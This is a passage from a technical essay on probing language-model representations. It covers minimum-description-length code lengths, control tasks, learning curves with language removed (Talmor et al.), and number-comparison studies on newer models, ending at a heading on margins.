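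This holds only if the horizontal axis is linear. Many learning curves use a logarithmic axis, which stretches out the region with few labels. In Voita and Titov's experiments, the final block contains half of the labels. A poor prediction among the first 50 labels adds no more to the code length than a poor prediction among the last 50, so when the dataset is large, code length only weakly reflects performance on very small samples.

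Researchers had already used learning curves for similar purposes. Voita and Titov mention *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (Yogatama and colleagues, 2019), which used them to evaluate how quickly a model learns a new task.

### Two representations with the same final loss

This example uses 1,024 yes-or-no labels, split into blocks that end at labels 16, 64, 256 and 1,024. The losses below are invented examples for probes on two representations, A and B.

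| Labels sent | Number in block | A: bits per label | A: total bits | B: bits per label | B: total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 16 | 1.00 | 16.0 | 1.00 | 16.0 |
| 17 to 64 | 48 | 0.40 | 19.2 | 0.95 | 45.6 |
| 65 to 256 | 192 | 0.20 | 38.4 | 0.70 | 134.4 |
| 257 to 1,024 | 768 | 0.15 | 115.2 | 0.15 | 115.2 |
| All | 1,024 | | 188.8 | | 311.2 |

Both probes predict equally well by the last block, so results from that block alone do not distinguish the representations. The online code is 122.4 bits shorter for A because the probe on A already predicted well after 16 labels. Both online codes are much shorter than the uniform code, which takes 1,024 bits.

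Voita and Titov also divide the online code into a data cost and a model cost. The data cost is the loss that a probe trained on all the labels would have on the whole dataset. The model cost is the rest, the extra bits needed because coding starts without that probe. If the final loss is 0.15 bits per label, the data cost is 1,024 × 0.15 = 153.6 bits for both representations, which leaves a model cost of 35.2 bits for A and 157.6 for B. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this remainder as the area on the graph between the learning curve and its final level. In the published version of their paper, Voita and Titov identify the model cost with "ease of extraction", which other researchers had wanted to account for but had not formalised.

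The split depends on which final loss the experimenter subtracts. The 0.15 in the example is the loss on labels the probe had not seen. A probe with as many weights as labels may fit its training labels almost perfectly, so its training loss would be close to zero. If the experimenter subtracted that loss instead, nearly all of A's 188.8 bits would be attributed to learning. The 122.4-bit difference between A and B is the same either way, as long as both have the same final loss.

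In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) examine the version with training loss and prove that, on average, the online code minus the final training loss is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights. The proof needs a condition that fails if the network underfits, or if it memorises so strongly that its weights practically identify the training labels. They tested this on image classifiers, not on probes. In three of 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, the difference was negative, which is impossible for a description length. All three were badly underfitted, with training accuracy below 25%. For probes with more weights than labels, memorisation is the more likely problem, so it seems safer to use the model cost to compare representations than to read it as the size of the probe's rule in bits.

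### Why a short code needs a regularity

The argument from few labels was missing the premise that a small sample would not have been enough without a strong regularity. A counting argument supports a related premise about code lengths.

There are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to assign 1,024 yes-or-no labels. A code fixed in advance gives each assignment a probability, and these probabilities add up to no more than one. A message of 188.8 bits corresponds to a probability of 2^−188.8, so at most 2^188.8 assignments can have a message that short. If each label came from a coin toss, the chance of getting one of these assignments would be at most 2^188.8 / 2^1024, or about 2^−835. Trying 1,000 different probes and reporting the shortest code would multiply this chance by at most 1,000, which has the same effect as adding about ten bits to the message.

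Blier and Ollivier prove a more general result. For uniformly random labels, the probability that any computer program can reproduce them using δ + 1 fewer bits than the uniform code is at most about 2^−δ, even if the program can use the inputs. They illustrate this by training a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with random labels in place of the true ones. Ordinary training can fit such labels perfectly, but the variational code length settled at that of the uniform code, with no information left in the weights.

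A short code is therefore excellent evidence that the labels are systematically related to the vectors, but much weaker evidence about the language model. The message for B, at 311.2 bits, is also far too short to be a coincidence, and text contains regularities that survive even in the vectors of a random encoder. Even the labels of a control task can be compressed a good deal, because a probe that has learned the arbitrary tag of "the" saves bits at every later "the". An experimenter still has to compare code lengths to draw conclusions about the language model.

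### Real and arbitrary tags in ELMo

For their main experiment, Voita and Titov used Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task, their control task and their default probe, which has two hidden layers and low selectivity. The first block contained 0.1% of the 950,028 training words, and each of the ten further blocks roughly doubled the total number of labels sent. ELMo's layer 0 contains word vectors without context, and layers 1 and 2 add context. Each cell below gives the figure for the real tags first, then the figure for the control task's arbitrary tags.

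| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kbits) | Online code (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the arbitrary tags than on the real ones, probably because a vector without context identifies the word, and with it the arbitrary tag, but can't separate the noun "run" from the verb. The online code is still shorter for the real tags, at 173 kbits compared with 302 for the arbitrary ones. The probe needs many more labels to reach its higher accuracy on the arbitrary tags. Accuracy alone would suggest that ELMo's word vectors encode random tags better than grammar.

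At layer 1, accuracy on the real and arbitrary tags differs by less than six percentage points, but the online code is more than five times as long for the arbitrary tags (515 kbits against 96). The code for the real tags is 53 times shorter than the uniform code. For the arbitrary tags, code length increases from layer to layer, as Voita and Titov expected. A word's identity presumably becomes harder to read as the network mixes in its context.

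The variational probes became smaller in a similar pattern. All of them began with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons.

| ELMo layer | Neurons left for real tags | Neurons left for arbitrary tags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 406, 33, 49 | 427, 214, 137 |
| 1 | 664, 55, 35 | 824, 272, 260 |
| 2 | 750, 75, 41 | 815, 308, 481 |

At layer 1, the remaining neurons have about 40,000 connections for the real tags and about 307,000 for the arbitrary ones. A linear probe on the full vector has about 46,000 weights, so for the real tags, training cut a two-million-weight probe to roughly the size of a linear one. Hewitt and Liang had to try restrictions on the probe by hand to get something similar.

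### Ten probes and five seeds

Voita and Titov repeated the comparison using probes with one or two hidden layers and 1,000, 500, 250, 100 or 50 units in each. At layer 0, the arbitrary tags gave higher accuracy in eight of the ten settings, and the real tags did so only when the hidden layers had 50 units. The online code was shorter for the real tags in all ten, so measuring code length made it unnecessary to find a small enough probe.

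The control code is longer than the code for the real tags in all these settings, but how much longer depends on the probe. For the real tags at layer 1, the online code varied only between 87 and 96 kbits. For the arbitrary tags, it ranged from 477 kbits with one hidden layer of 1,000 units to 790 kbits with one of 50. Small probes are bad at memorising, so they need longer codes for the arbitrary tags. The ratio of the two codes therefore varies from about 5 to about 9.

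Changing the random seed was enough to reverse the accuracy ranking of ELMo's two contextual layers. With seed 1, layer 1 scored 97.48% and layer 2 scored 97.31%. With seed 0, layer 1 scored 97.38% and layer 2 scored 97.48%, a difference of about 57 of the 56,684 test words. The code lengths of the two layers remained clearly different over five seeds. One reason may be that a code length adds up losses from ten probes over almost the whole training set, while each accuracy comes from a single probe and a much smaller test set.

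### The first block already has 950 labels

Voita and Titov write that "this structure can be revealed with a few training examples". In this experiment, "a few" means about 950, the size of the first block. Alice sends these labels with the uniform code, which takes about 5 kbits regardless of the representation or set of tags. The results therefore don't show how well a probe does with 20 or 100 tagged words.

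The standard probe lowers its learning rate and stops training according to its loss on a development set of 40,117 labelled words. The description implies that the probes trained on small blocks followed the same procedure. If so, training a probe on 950 labels also relied on the 40,117 development labels, which weakens the experiment as evidence of learning from 950 labels. Bob would also need the development labels to train an identical probe, yet the code length doesn't include them. This hardly affects the comparison between real and arbitrary tags, since the same procedure was used for both.

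### Trained and random ELMo on seven tasks

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy in which random matrices replaced all the weights above layer 0. They used seven tasks in which the probe receives the vectors of one or two marked spans in a sentence. For example, in semantic role labelling it predicts how a phrase relates to a verb, and in coreference it classifies whether two expressions refer to the same thing. The next table gives the results for layer 1, again in pairs with the trained model first. The last column gives the online code for the layer 0 word vectors, which both models share.

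| Task | Training labels | Accuracy (%) | Online code (kbits) | Layer 0 (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 2,070,382 | 97.8 / 95.7 | 192 / 294 | 462 |
| Phrase types | 1,851,590 | 86.4 / 77.6 | 570 / 1,081 | 1,149 |
| Grammatical dependencies | 203,919 | 94.0 / 90.3 | 74 / 106 | 175 |
| Named entities | 128,738 | 95.0 / 93.5 | 27 / 35 | 40 |
| Semantic roles | 598,983 | 91.9 / 84.4 | 212 / 365 | 381 |
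| Coreference | 207,830 | 92.9 / 90.7 | 51 / 65 | 60 |
| Relations between nouns | 6,851 | 75.2 / 69.1 | 8.8 / 11.8 | 15.9 |

The trained model has a shorter online code and higher accuracy than the random model on every task, so here code length magnifies differences that accuracy already shows. For part of speech, the random model's accuracy is only two percentage points lower, but its code is one and a half times as long.

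Voita and Titov conclude that context helps the random model at most half as much as the trained one. They measure this by compression, which is the length of the uniform code divided by the length of the code being evaluated. For part of speech, compression rises from 24.5 at layer 0 to 38.5 for the random model and 58.8 for the trained one, which fits their description. In bits, the random layers shorten the 462 kbit code from layer 0 by 168 kbits, and the trained layers shorten it by 270, so random mixing of neighbouring words achieves more than 60% of the trained layers' reduction. For semantic roles, the random layers shorten the code by only 16 kbits, compared with 169 for the trained layers. On coreference, the random layers make the online code longer than at layer 0. How much ELMo's training on context contributed evidently depends on the task, and to some extent on whether one counts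 bits or ratios.

The relations task comes closest to learning from few labels in the everyday sense, because its first block has about seven examples for 19 possible relations. The trained model's advantage on this task is 3 kbits out of 11.8, about a quarter, which is similar to its advantage on named entities and coreference.

### Do little data and a small probe measure the same thing?

The variational code measures how large a probe has to be, and the online code measures how much data it needs. Voita and Titov regard the two codes as estimates of the same quantity and found that they agreed. They infer that learning from little data and succeeding with a small probe "reflect the same property", the strength of the regularity.

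There is a mathematical basis for expecting agreement. According to Grünwald and Roos, the standard codes all have roughly the same length for sufficiently regular models with *k* adjustable numbers:

L ≈ (loss of the best-fitting model) + (*k*/2) log₂ *n* + constant

For the online code, this holds only on average. Under this formula, a model with fewer parameters also takes fewer bits to learn, as Voita and Titov claim. But the formula describes what happens as *n* grows while *k* stays fixed, and probes are usually far from that situation. A linear yes-or-no probe on vectors of 1,024 numbers has 1,025 parameters. With 1,024 labels, the middle term alone would be about 5,100 bits, five times the length of the uniform code. For ELMo and the two-million-weight probe, the middle term would be about 200 times the length of the online code that Voita and Titov measured. Blier and Ollivier also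 point out that deep networks usually satisfy none of the formula's assumptions.

The evidence is therefore experimental, and it is mixed. Blier and Ollivier compared the same two kinds of code on images. For MNIST, the uniform code takes 199 kbits, their best online code 4.1, and their best variational code 22.2 (24.1 in the paper's running text). For CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures are 166, 45.3 and 89.0 kbits. Under the variational code, the regularity in MNIST would seem to take about five times as many bits to describe as under the online code.

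Blier and Ollivier suggest several explanations. Training may not have found the best distribution over the weights, or the simple family of distributions they used may have contained no good one. The ideal Bayesian code might also be longer than the online code. They doubt that the prior was the cause, because several priors gave similar results. They also chose the best network separately for each code, and the variational code favoured smaller networks, so the comparison doesn't hold the network constant. Voita and Titov, who used a different variational method, suspect that Blier and Ollivier's method was the cause. They may well be right, but then the agreement between the codes depends on choosing a good method, and an experimenter with a new task can't assume that the codes will agree.

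Even in Voita and Titov's own results, the variational and online codes sometimes disagree. For named entities, the variational code is shorter for ELMo's layer 1 than for layer 2 (27 kbits against 30), but the online code is slightly shorter for layer 2 (26 against 27). The same reversal occurs for relations between nouns. For coreference at layer 2, the variational code is shorter for the random model than for the trained one (54.3 against 56.8), but the online code is longer (65 against 55).

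For phrase types at layer 1, the online code is almost twice as long for the random model as for the trained one, but the pruned variational probes are nearly the same size. The probe keeps 1,011, 53 and 227 neurons for the trained model and 1,001, 57 and 235 for the random model. Counting neurons is a crude substitute for measuring the probe's code length in bits, but anyone who judged the strength of the regularity by the size of the pruned probe would have seen hardly any difference between the two models.

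In principle, a rule can also have one property without the other. A small network can compute the rule "yes if an odd number of these ten components are positive", but ordinary training typically needs very many examples to find it. The two properties agree convincingly for real and arbitrary tags, where the arbitrary tags need both more labels and several times as many connections. But the contrast between a grammatical category and a random dictionary is extreme, and it may not be typical of the comparisons researchers care about.

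### Slow learning and missing information

By the counting argument, a short code indicates a regularity, but a long code doesn't show that there is none. Representation B is an example. After 64 labels, Alice has sent 61.6 bits for B, compared with 64 for the uniform code. Someone who stopped the experiment there would have found almost no relation between B and the labels, but by the last block, the loss is as low for B as for A.

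The same thing happens with real networks. After 1,000 images, Blier and Ollivier's best network for CIFAR-10 predicted new labels better than the uniform code. But it had predicted the earlier ones so badly that its total message stayed longer than the uniform code's until 5,000 images. It eventually reached 93% accuracy and the shortest online code of the five networks they compared. The images had contained the information all along, but the large network had overfitted its first small samples. Blier and Ollivier shortened the code by letting Alice and Bob switch between models during transmission, for example between copies of one network trained for different lengths of time. The images and labels were the same, so part of the original length came from the learner.

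Slow learning, like failure on a small sample, is therefore evidence only against a regularity that this kind of probe finds easily. This matters when researchers want a long code. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021), for example, uses online codes in work on removing demographic information from a classifier's representations. A longer code after the removal means that an eavesdropper with the same probe needs more labels to recover someone's demographic group, but it doesn't guarantee that the information is gone.

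### Code length in 2025 and 2026

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still presents the variational and online codes as the two standard ways to compute a code length with neural networks. The online code is easier to apply because it only requires training an ordinary probe repeatedly, while the variational code needs a special probe with a different loss.

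Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) use the online code for a new purpose in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*. A highlight explanation scores each word of the input by its importance to the model's answer. Sun and colleagues gave five open models, the largest with about seven billion parameters, a question and a passage that contradicted what the model had learned in training. One passage says that the Welsh football club Newport County has its headquarters in Ankara. The model may answer from the passage or from memory, and a good explanation should let a reader tell which source it used.

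To test this, they trained a probe to predict whether the model had relied on the passage, using the five highest importance scores in the passage. Each prediction came from a probe trained only on the earlier examples. They report the online code length in bits per example, where lower is better. They also computed the mutual information between scores and answers, but considered it prone to overfitting because it doesn't penalize complexity.

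The two measures gave similar results. When the passage contradicted the model's memory, two common kinds of explanation, gradients and attention weights, removed about 9% of the uncertainty about the model's behaviour by the mutual information measure. The most informative kind, which masks one word at a time and records how the answer changes, removed about 20% in half of the combinations of model and dataset. This probe is not given the model's vectors, so its code length measures how quickly someone could learn to interpret the explanation. The average code length per example is not directly comparable between datasets of different sizes, because a longer series contains more predictions from a well-trained probe.

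## Learning curves with the language taken away

An online code adds up losses over the whole training set, so much of its length can come from probes that already have plenty of labels. When Talmor and colleagues tested whether language models capture simple reasoning, they instead summarised learning curves by giving the most weight to the smallest training sets. They also reran every task with most of the sentence deleted, to find out whether the model needed the missing words.

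The experiments tested five models: BERT-base, BERT-large, BERT-WWM, RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large. BERT-WWM (for whole-word masking) is a version of BERT-large whose training hid whole words instead of pieces of words. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was trained on ten times as much text. All five models date from 2018 and 2019, so their scores don't show what current systems can do. The experiments are still useful for their method, because they include tasks where a learning curve alone would have been misleading.

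### Filling in a blank

BERT and RoBERTa learned by predicting hidden words in text, so Talmor and colleagues turned six of their eight tasks into sentences with one blank. In the age comparison task, the sentence begins "A 21 year old person is ___ than me in age" and then gives the speaker's age. The possible answers are "younger" and "older".

1. Run the language model on the sentence and take its vector at the blank.
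2. Pass the vector to the model's output head, a small network with one hidden layer that scores every word in the vocabulary.
3. Discard all the scores except those of the two to five candidate answers.
4. Take the candidate with the highest score as the model's answer.

This gives the zero-shot score, without any training. For the rest of the learning curve, the experimenters keep the vectors fixed and train the head on 62, 125, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples. Always-never, a task about how often something is true, has only 1,000 training examples.

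Talmor and colleagues assume that if the vectors are useful for a task, a few examples will be enough to adapt the model to the task's unfamiliar wording. Pre-training has already fitted the head, so a good score after 62 labels may mean only that the head needed a slight adjustment.

Even the zero-shot score depends somewhat on labels. The experimenters tried several phrasings for each task and kept the one with the highest average zero-shot accuracy across the models. They trained no weights on the labelled examples, but they needed the labels to choose the phrasing.

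The other two tasks have answers that may be too long for a single blank. Here the model reads the question with each candidate answer in turn, and a new head turns the first token's vector into a score. This head starts with random weights, so a zero-shot result would be meaningless, and training adjusts the whole language model as well as the head. These two learning curves are therefore weaker evidence about the vectors the model had before training. When Talmor and colleagues ran age comparison in this format too, the models needed more examples, although RoBERTa-large still learned fastest.

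### WS and MAX

Talmor and colleagues reduce each learning curve to two numbers. MAX is the highest accuracy anywhere on the curve. WS is a weighted average in which *a*ₙ stands for the accuracy after *n* labels:

WS = 0.23 *a*₆₂ + 0.20 *a*₁₂₅ + 0.17 *a*₂₅₀ + 0.14 *a*₅₀₀ + 0.11 *a*₁₀₀₀ + 0.08 *a*₂₀₀₀ + 0.07 *a*₄₀₀₀

The three smallest training sets have 60% of the weight in WS, and the largest has 7%. Suppose a model's accuracy is 70, 72, 78, 88, 96, 99 and 100% as the training set grows. Its MAX is 100 and its WS is 82. Another model that stays at 98% until it reaches 100% on the largest set has the same MAX but a WS of 98.

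WS is related to the online code, but it measures the height of the curve as well as its steepness. A model that starts at 98% and learns nothing from the labels still gets a WS of 98. This is reasonable for measuring what pre-training contributed, since the model did well without the labels. WS also has to be compared with chance, because a WS of 49 is no better than guessing between two answers but well above guessing among three.

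### Four ways to check a learning curve

The no-language control removes everything except the blank and the words or numbers needed to work out the answer. An age comparison becomes "24 ___ 55", and the nonsense words "blah" and "ya" replace "older" and "younger" as answers. The input doesn't indicate that the numbers are ages or that the model should compare them, so the model has to learn both from the labels. These labels still follow a rule, unlike the arbitrary tags in Hewitt and Liang's control task. If a model learns the stripped version as fast as the full sentence, it gained little from the sentence's language.

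Talmor and colleagues subtract the control accuracy from the normal accuracy at each training size, count negative differences as zero, and average the results with the same weights as in WS. They call this average language sensitivity.

The perturbed-language control is milder. It replaces a few key words with nonsense and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. In the age comparison task, "age" and "than" might become "da" and "blah".

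For the baseline, the experimenters replace the language model with GloVe vectors, which give each word the same 50 numbers in every context. They join the vectors of the first 20 tokens into a list of 1,000 numbers and pass it to a head of the same design. GloVe vectors are also trained on large amounts of text, so the baseline still has some pre-training, though none on context. The baseline's head starts with random weights, so if RoBERTa leads after 62 labels, part of the lead may come from RoBERTa's trained head rather than its vectors. For the two question-answering tasks, the baseline is ESIM, a network designed for pairs of texts, again with GloVe vectors.

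The remaining check freezes the first layer of the output head and trains only the last. If accuracy stays high, a linear adjustment of the first layer's output was enough.

### Comparing two ages

The training examples used ages from 43 to 120 and the test examples ages from 15 to 38, so a model could not succeed by memorising the numbers it had seen. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Model | Zero-shot (%) | WS | MAX | Sensitivity, no language | Sensitivity, perturbed language | WS, last layer only | MAX, last layer only |
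|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 98 | 98 | 100 | 51 | 31 | 97 | 100 |
| BERT-WWM | 70 | 82 | 100 | 15 | 13 | 69 | 85 |
| RoBERTa-base | 68 | 75 | 91 | 25 | 24 | 69 | 84 |
| BERT-large | 50 | 52 | 57 | 0 | 1 | 50 | 51 |
| BERT-base | 49 | 49 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Baseline | 49 | 58 | 79 | 0 | 0 | | |

RoBERTa-large passes every check. It is almost perfect before training, far ahead of the baseline, and falls to chance when the sentence disappears.

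BERT-WWM also reaches 100%, but more slowly, a difference that MAX alone doesn't show. Its sensitivity of 15 means that its weighted accuracy on inputs like "24 ___ 55" was still at least 67, well above chance. It evidently learned a good part of the task from the labels, and Talmor and colleagues conclude that it solved the task partly during fine-tuning. The last-layer result supports this, since the model's MAX drops to 85 when the first layer of the head can't change.

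Oddly, RoBERTa-large learned nothing from the stripped inputs, although BERT-WWM did. This is probably because the vector at the blank contains a comparison only when the sentence calls for one, and "24 ___ 55" could also be a range or a sports score. High sensitivity can therefore come from good performance with the full sentence, poor performance without it, or both, so a sensitivity of 51 does not imply more than three times as much knowledge as a sensitivity of 15.

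BERT-large does worse than the GloVe baseline, with a MAX of 57 against 79. GloVe vectors preserve the identity and position of every word, so a head trained on enough labels can learn to compare the numbers. BERT-large's head receives only the vector at the position of the blank. That vector apparently contains little information about which number is larger, though the information may exist elsewhere in the model.

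### All eight tasks

The next table compares RoBERTa-large with the baseline. In "Always-never", the model judges how often a statement such as "a chicken has horns" is true, choosing from five answers that range from "never" to "always". In "Property conjunction", it chooses something that has two given properties, such as an object located at hand and used for writing, from options such as "pen", "spoon" and "computer". In the tasks that require combining two comparisons or two facts, it finds the oldest of three people or the year a musician's band first formed.

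| Task | Chance (%) | Zero-shot (%) | WS | Baseline WS | MAX | Baseline MAX | Sensitivity, no language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing ages | 50 | 98 | 98 | 58 | 100 | 79 | 51 |
| Comparing sizes of objects | 50 | 84 | 88 | 57 | 91 | 74 | 26 |
| Negation with antonyms | 50 | 75 | 85 | 67 | 91 | 80 | 21 |
| Shared category of two things | 33 | 45 | 50 | 33 | 56 | 47 | 3 |
| Property conjunction | 33 | none | 49 | 39 | 87 | 49 | 4 |
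| Always-never | 20 | 14 | 44 | 46 | 55 | 56 | 5 |
| Oldest of three people | 33 | 29 | 36 | 35 | 49 | 48 | 2 |
| Combining two facts | 33 | none | 42 | 49 | 50 | 54 | 2 |

In always-never, RoBERTa-large improves from 14% to 55% with training, but the baseline follows almost the same curve and finishes one point higher. RoBERTa-large loses only 5 points when the language is removed. Always giving the most common answer, "sometimes", would score 35.5%. Much of the improvement probably comes from learning which answers are common and which suit each type of sentence. BERT-WWM, the best model on this task, answered "sometimes" to every question about whether a dish with one food contains another. It chose "often" or "rarely" less than 1% of the time, although these were the right answers for 19% of the training data.

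The paper's closing summary lists always-never among RoBERTa-large's successes. This contradicts the paper's results and its table of successes, so Talmor and colleagues presumably meant age comparison.

Property conjunction is harder to interpret. RoBERTa-large reaches 87% where the baseline reaches only 49%, and it can't have memorised the answers, since the training and test questions concern different concepts. Pre-training must have helped, unless the advantage comes from the architecture. But the WS of 49 shows that most of the improvement came late. Removing the language lowers the score by only 4 points, and replacing words like "and" with nonsense lowers it by 2. Talmor and colleagues find it hard to determine whether the skill existed before fine-tuning.

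The low sensitivity arises at least partly because the control still gives the model "hand", "writing" and the candidate "pen", which pre-training has taught it to associate. But the control does show that RoBERTa-large barely needed the sentence requiring both properties at once. In a second version of the task, Talmor and colleagues replaced "and" with "but not", so that the right answer had one property and lacked the other. The models reached 79% to 96%, again with little sensitivity to the language. They could have learned from the labels whether to prefer the candidate that matched both words or only one, without interpreting "and" or "but not".

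### What the controls add to fast learning

An experimenter can credit pre-training with a skill only if the model learns quickly and outperforms both the baseline and the no-language control on the same task. A model can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others. On negation with antonyms, BERT-large reaches a WS of 70 and a MAX of 82, only slightly above the baseline's 67 and 80. On always-never, BERT-large loses 8 points without the language, but its WS is 45, one point below the baseline. Property conjunction shows a large gap to the baseline in MAX but almost no gap to the no-language control.

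By this standard, RoBERTa-large clearly succeeds at comparing ages, comparing objects and handling negation. The object comparison is perhaps the most impressive, because the model has to supply the sizes itself. The training examples were about animals, and the test examples were about other things, such as nails and airplanes. In the zero-shot setting, the model tended to call almost anything "larger" than the sun, but its other errors were mostly between objects of similar size.

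On four of the eight tasks, all the language models did poorly compared with the controls. BERT-WWM did reach 65% on finding the oldest of three people, against 48% for the baseline, but only as it approached 4,000 examples. Its zero-shot score was 33%, which is chance. A skill that appears this late may have come from the labels, so the researchers don't credit it to pre-training.

The category task shows a weakness of reporting sensitivity as a single number. RoBERTa-large tends to answer "bird" instead of "animal" when asked what a crow and a horse both are. When a wrong category was closer than the right one to one of the two things, the models chose the wrong category 80% of the time, ignoring the other thing. Even so, RoBERTa-base had a sensitivity of 18 to removing the language. Its performance depended on something in the sentence but did not drop when the key words were replaced,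 so the model wasn't using the part that asks for a shared category.

### Ages in a sentence about birth years

RoBERTa-large's success with ages was also narrow. Talmor and colleagues wrote a second sentence that compares two people by their years of birth, then, without any training, tested the model with both ages and birth years in each sentence.

| Sentence | Numbers typical of ages | Numbers typical of birth years |
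|---|---|---|
| Compares people by age | 98% correct | always answers "older" |
| Compares people by year of birth | 12% correct | 76% correct |

In the birth-year sentence, the model usually ranks someone born in 1980 as older than someone born in 2000, even though 1980 is the smaller number. But if the years are 20 and 35, it gets nearly every comparison backwards.

With two possible answers, a score of 12% is as far from guessing as 88%. The model is comparing the numbers consistently but using the rule for ages. Talmor and colleagues infer that its answers depend only on the values, not on the sentence. This explains three of the four results, but not the one where birth years appear in the sentence about ages. There, a rule based only on the values should treat the smaller year as the older person, but the model answers "older" every time. Talmor and colleagues suggest that a slight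 general preference for "older" may be responsible.

The no-language control had seemed to show that RoBERTa-large depends heavily on the sentence. The two findings are compatible if the model can compare only when given a sentence about people and age, but the numbers largely determine the direction of the comparison. High language sensitivity therefore shows that the words affect the score, but not that the model responds to their meaning. A learning curve whose training and test examples all use the same sentence wouldn't show that either.

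### The same tasks on more models

In *Life after BERT*, Lialin, Zhao and colleagues (2022) repeated the zero-shot tests on 29 models from eight families. They reproduced RoBERTa-large's result on ages almost exactly, at 98.6%. T5, whose largest tested version has 2.8 billion parameters, scored 100% on ages and 90% on objects. Larger models did not always score higher. The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 51.9% on ages, while a version half its size scored 69.6%. On always-never, the best of the 29 models scored 37.9%, barely above the 36.1% from always choosing the most common answer.

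They also found that zero-shot scores can be unstable. Adding a full stop at the end of the sentence changed accuracy by more than ten points in 6% of the combinations of model and task. Most versions of GPT-2 were about 80% accurate on people aged 10 to 20 but only about 20% accurate on those aged 30 to 40.

Fine-tuning removed most of these failures, although the best score on always-never was still about 60%. BERT-large reached 98.8% on ages, and RoBERTa-large reached 100% on finding the oldest of three people. With fixed vectors, Talmor and colleagues had got at most 57% and 49% from the same two models. Differences this large suggest that Lialin and colleagues trained the language model itself and not just its head. If so, their fine-tuned scores are weak evidence of what the models had learned in pre-training, especially as they ran no controls with the language removed.

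### Comparing numbers in newer models

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models which of two numbers is larger when one is in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The seven open models they probed have seven or eight billion parameters, about 20 times as many as RoBERTa-large. All seven could compare numbers in the same notation perfectly. With mixed notation and one worked example in the prompt, the models answered only 50% to 70% of the questions correctly. GPT-4.1, a larger model from OpenAI, scored 94%.

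A linear probe on the vector of the prompt's last token predicted the right answer 93.5% to 98.9% of the time. For Llama-2-7B, the probe scored 98.4% and the model's own answers scored 50.8%. A model can therefore have a low zero-shot score even when the answer is easy to extract from its vectors, which fits Talmor and colleagues' warning that failure does not entail a missing skill.

The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which was trained on labelled comparisons, while the model's answer came from a single example. When Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned the models to answer in words, average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 91.6%. Adding the probe's loss to the training objective raised it to 94.8%. To tell how much of the probe's accuracy came from information already in the vectors and how much from training on the labels, we would want its scores at 62 or 125 labels and a version of the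 question without language.

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, found something closer to the birth-year failure. They asked Qwen3 and Olmo-3 models (4 to 32 billion parameters) questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The models did well when the two quantities were far apart and badly when they were close. To explain the errors, the researchers fitted simple regressions that predict how strongly a model prefers one answer.

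For the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 on metric lengths, the true ratio of the two quantities explained 69% of the variation in preference. Two cruder cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 82%. Among pairs that differed by a factor of less than about 1.6, the cues still explained 76% and the true ratio only 2%. Changing the model's internal vectors along directions linked to these cues also shifted its answers. The model appears to add up the separate cues from the number and the unit, which gives the right answer when they agree or one is much stronger. This is more sophisticated than ignoring the sentence, as RoBERTa-large seemed to do, but less so than working out the two quantities and comparing them.

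Other work looks at facts that the model has to recall before comparing them. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) used 5,000 questions about pairs of people or places, after removing those whose individual facts the model didn't know. Accuracy was around 75% for years of birth and death and 56% for latitude. The paper also found a few directions in the vectors that predict these years and latitudes. Changing the vectors along these directions changed the model's yes-or-no answers, which is evidence that the model uses the information.

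Language models may also rank two entities without using their own numerical knowledge. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) reports that this happens often. It tests whether models favour the more popular entity, respond to the order in which the question names the two, or pick the one whose name tends to occur near words like "longest". These cues often point to the right answer, so a model that relies on them can appear to be using numerical knowledge. The no-language control would not remove the cues, because it keeps the entities' names.

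## How many labels a probe needs

The argument from few labels relies on two unquantified terms, a "strong regularity" and a "small sample". Code length measures the strength of the regularity, but only after the probes have been trained. For a linear probe, simple geometry can estimate before training how many labels are needed. The estimate depends on how far apart the classes are and how the vectors vary within each class.

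### Fitting any labels at all

There are eight ways to label three points in a plane "yes" or "no". If the points don't all lie on one line, a straight line can separate the yeses from the noes in all eight. Four points can be labelled in 16 ways, and a straight line can separate the yeses from the noes in at most 14 of them.

A linear probe on vectors of *d* numbers draws a flat boundary in *d* dimensions. It can fit any labelling of up to *d* + 1 examples, as long as they are in general position (in a plane, this means that no three lie on a line). The probe has *d* + 1 unknowns, which are its *d* weights and one offset. Requiring a score of +1 for every yes and −1 for every no gives one linear equation per example. With *d* + 1 examples in general position, there are as many equations as unknowns, and they have a solution whatever the labels are.

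In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how quickly this freedom shrinks as points are added. For *n* points in general position in *d* dimensions, the share of all labellings that a linear probe can fit equals the probability of getting at most *d* heads in *n* − 1 tosses of a fair coin. That probability is one half when *n* = 2(*d* + 1). For ELMo's vectors of 1,024 numbers, a linear probe can fit every labelling of 1,025 points and half the labellings of 2,050. At 2,300 points, it can fit only about one labelling in ten million.

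Many open models with seven or eight billion parameters have vectors of 4,096 numbers, which raises the limit to 4,097 points. A perfect score on 100 training labels is therefore not evidence about the representation. The main exception is when vectors repeat, as in ELMo's layer 0, because a probe must give identical vectors the same label.

If the classes are well separated, a probe can learn in 4,096 dimensions from far fewer than thousands of labels. Cover's result doesn't rule this out, because it only describes what a linear probe could fit in the worst case.

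### Margins and mistakes

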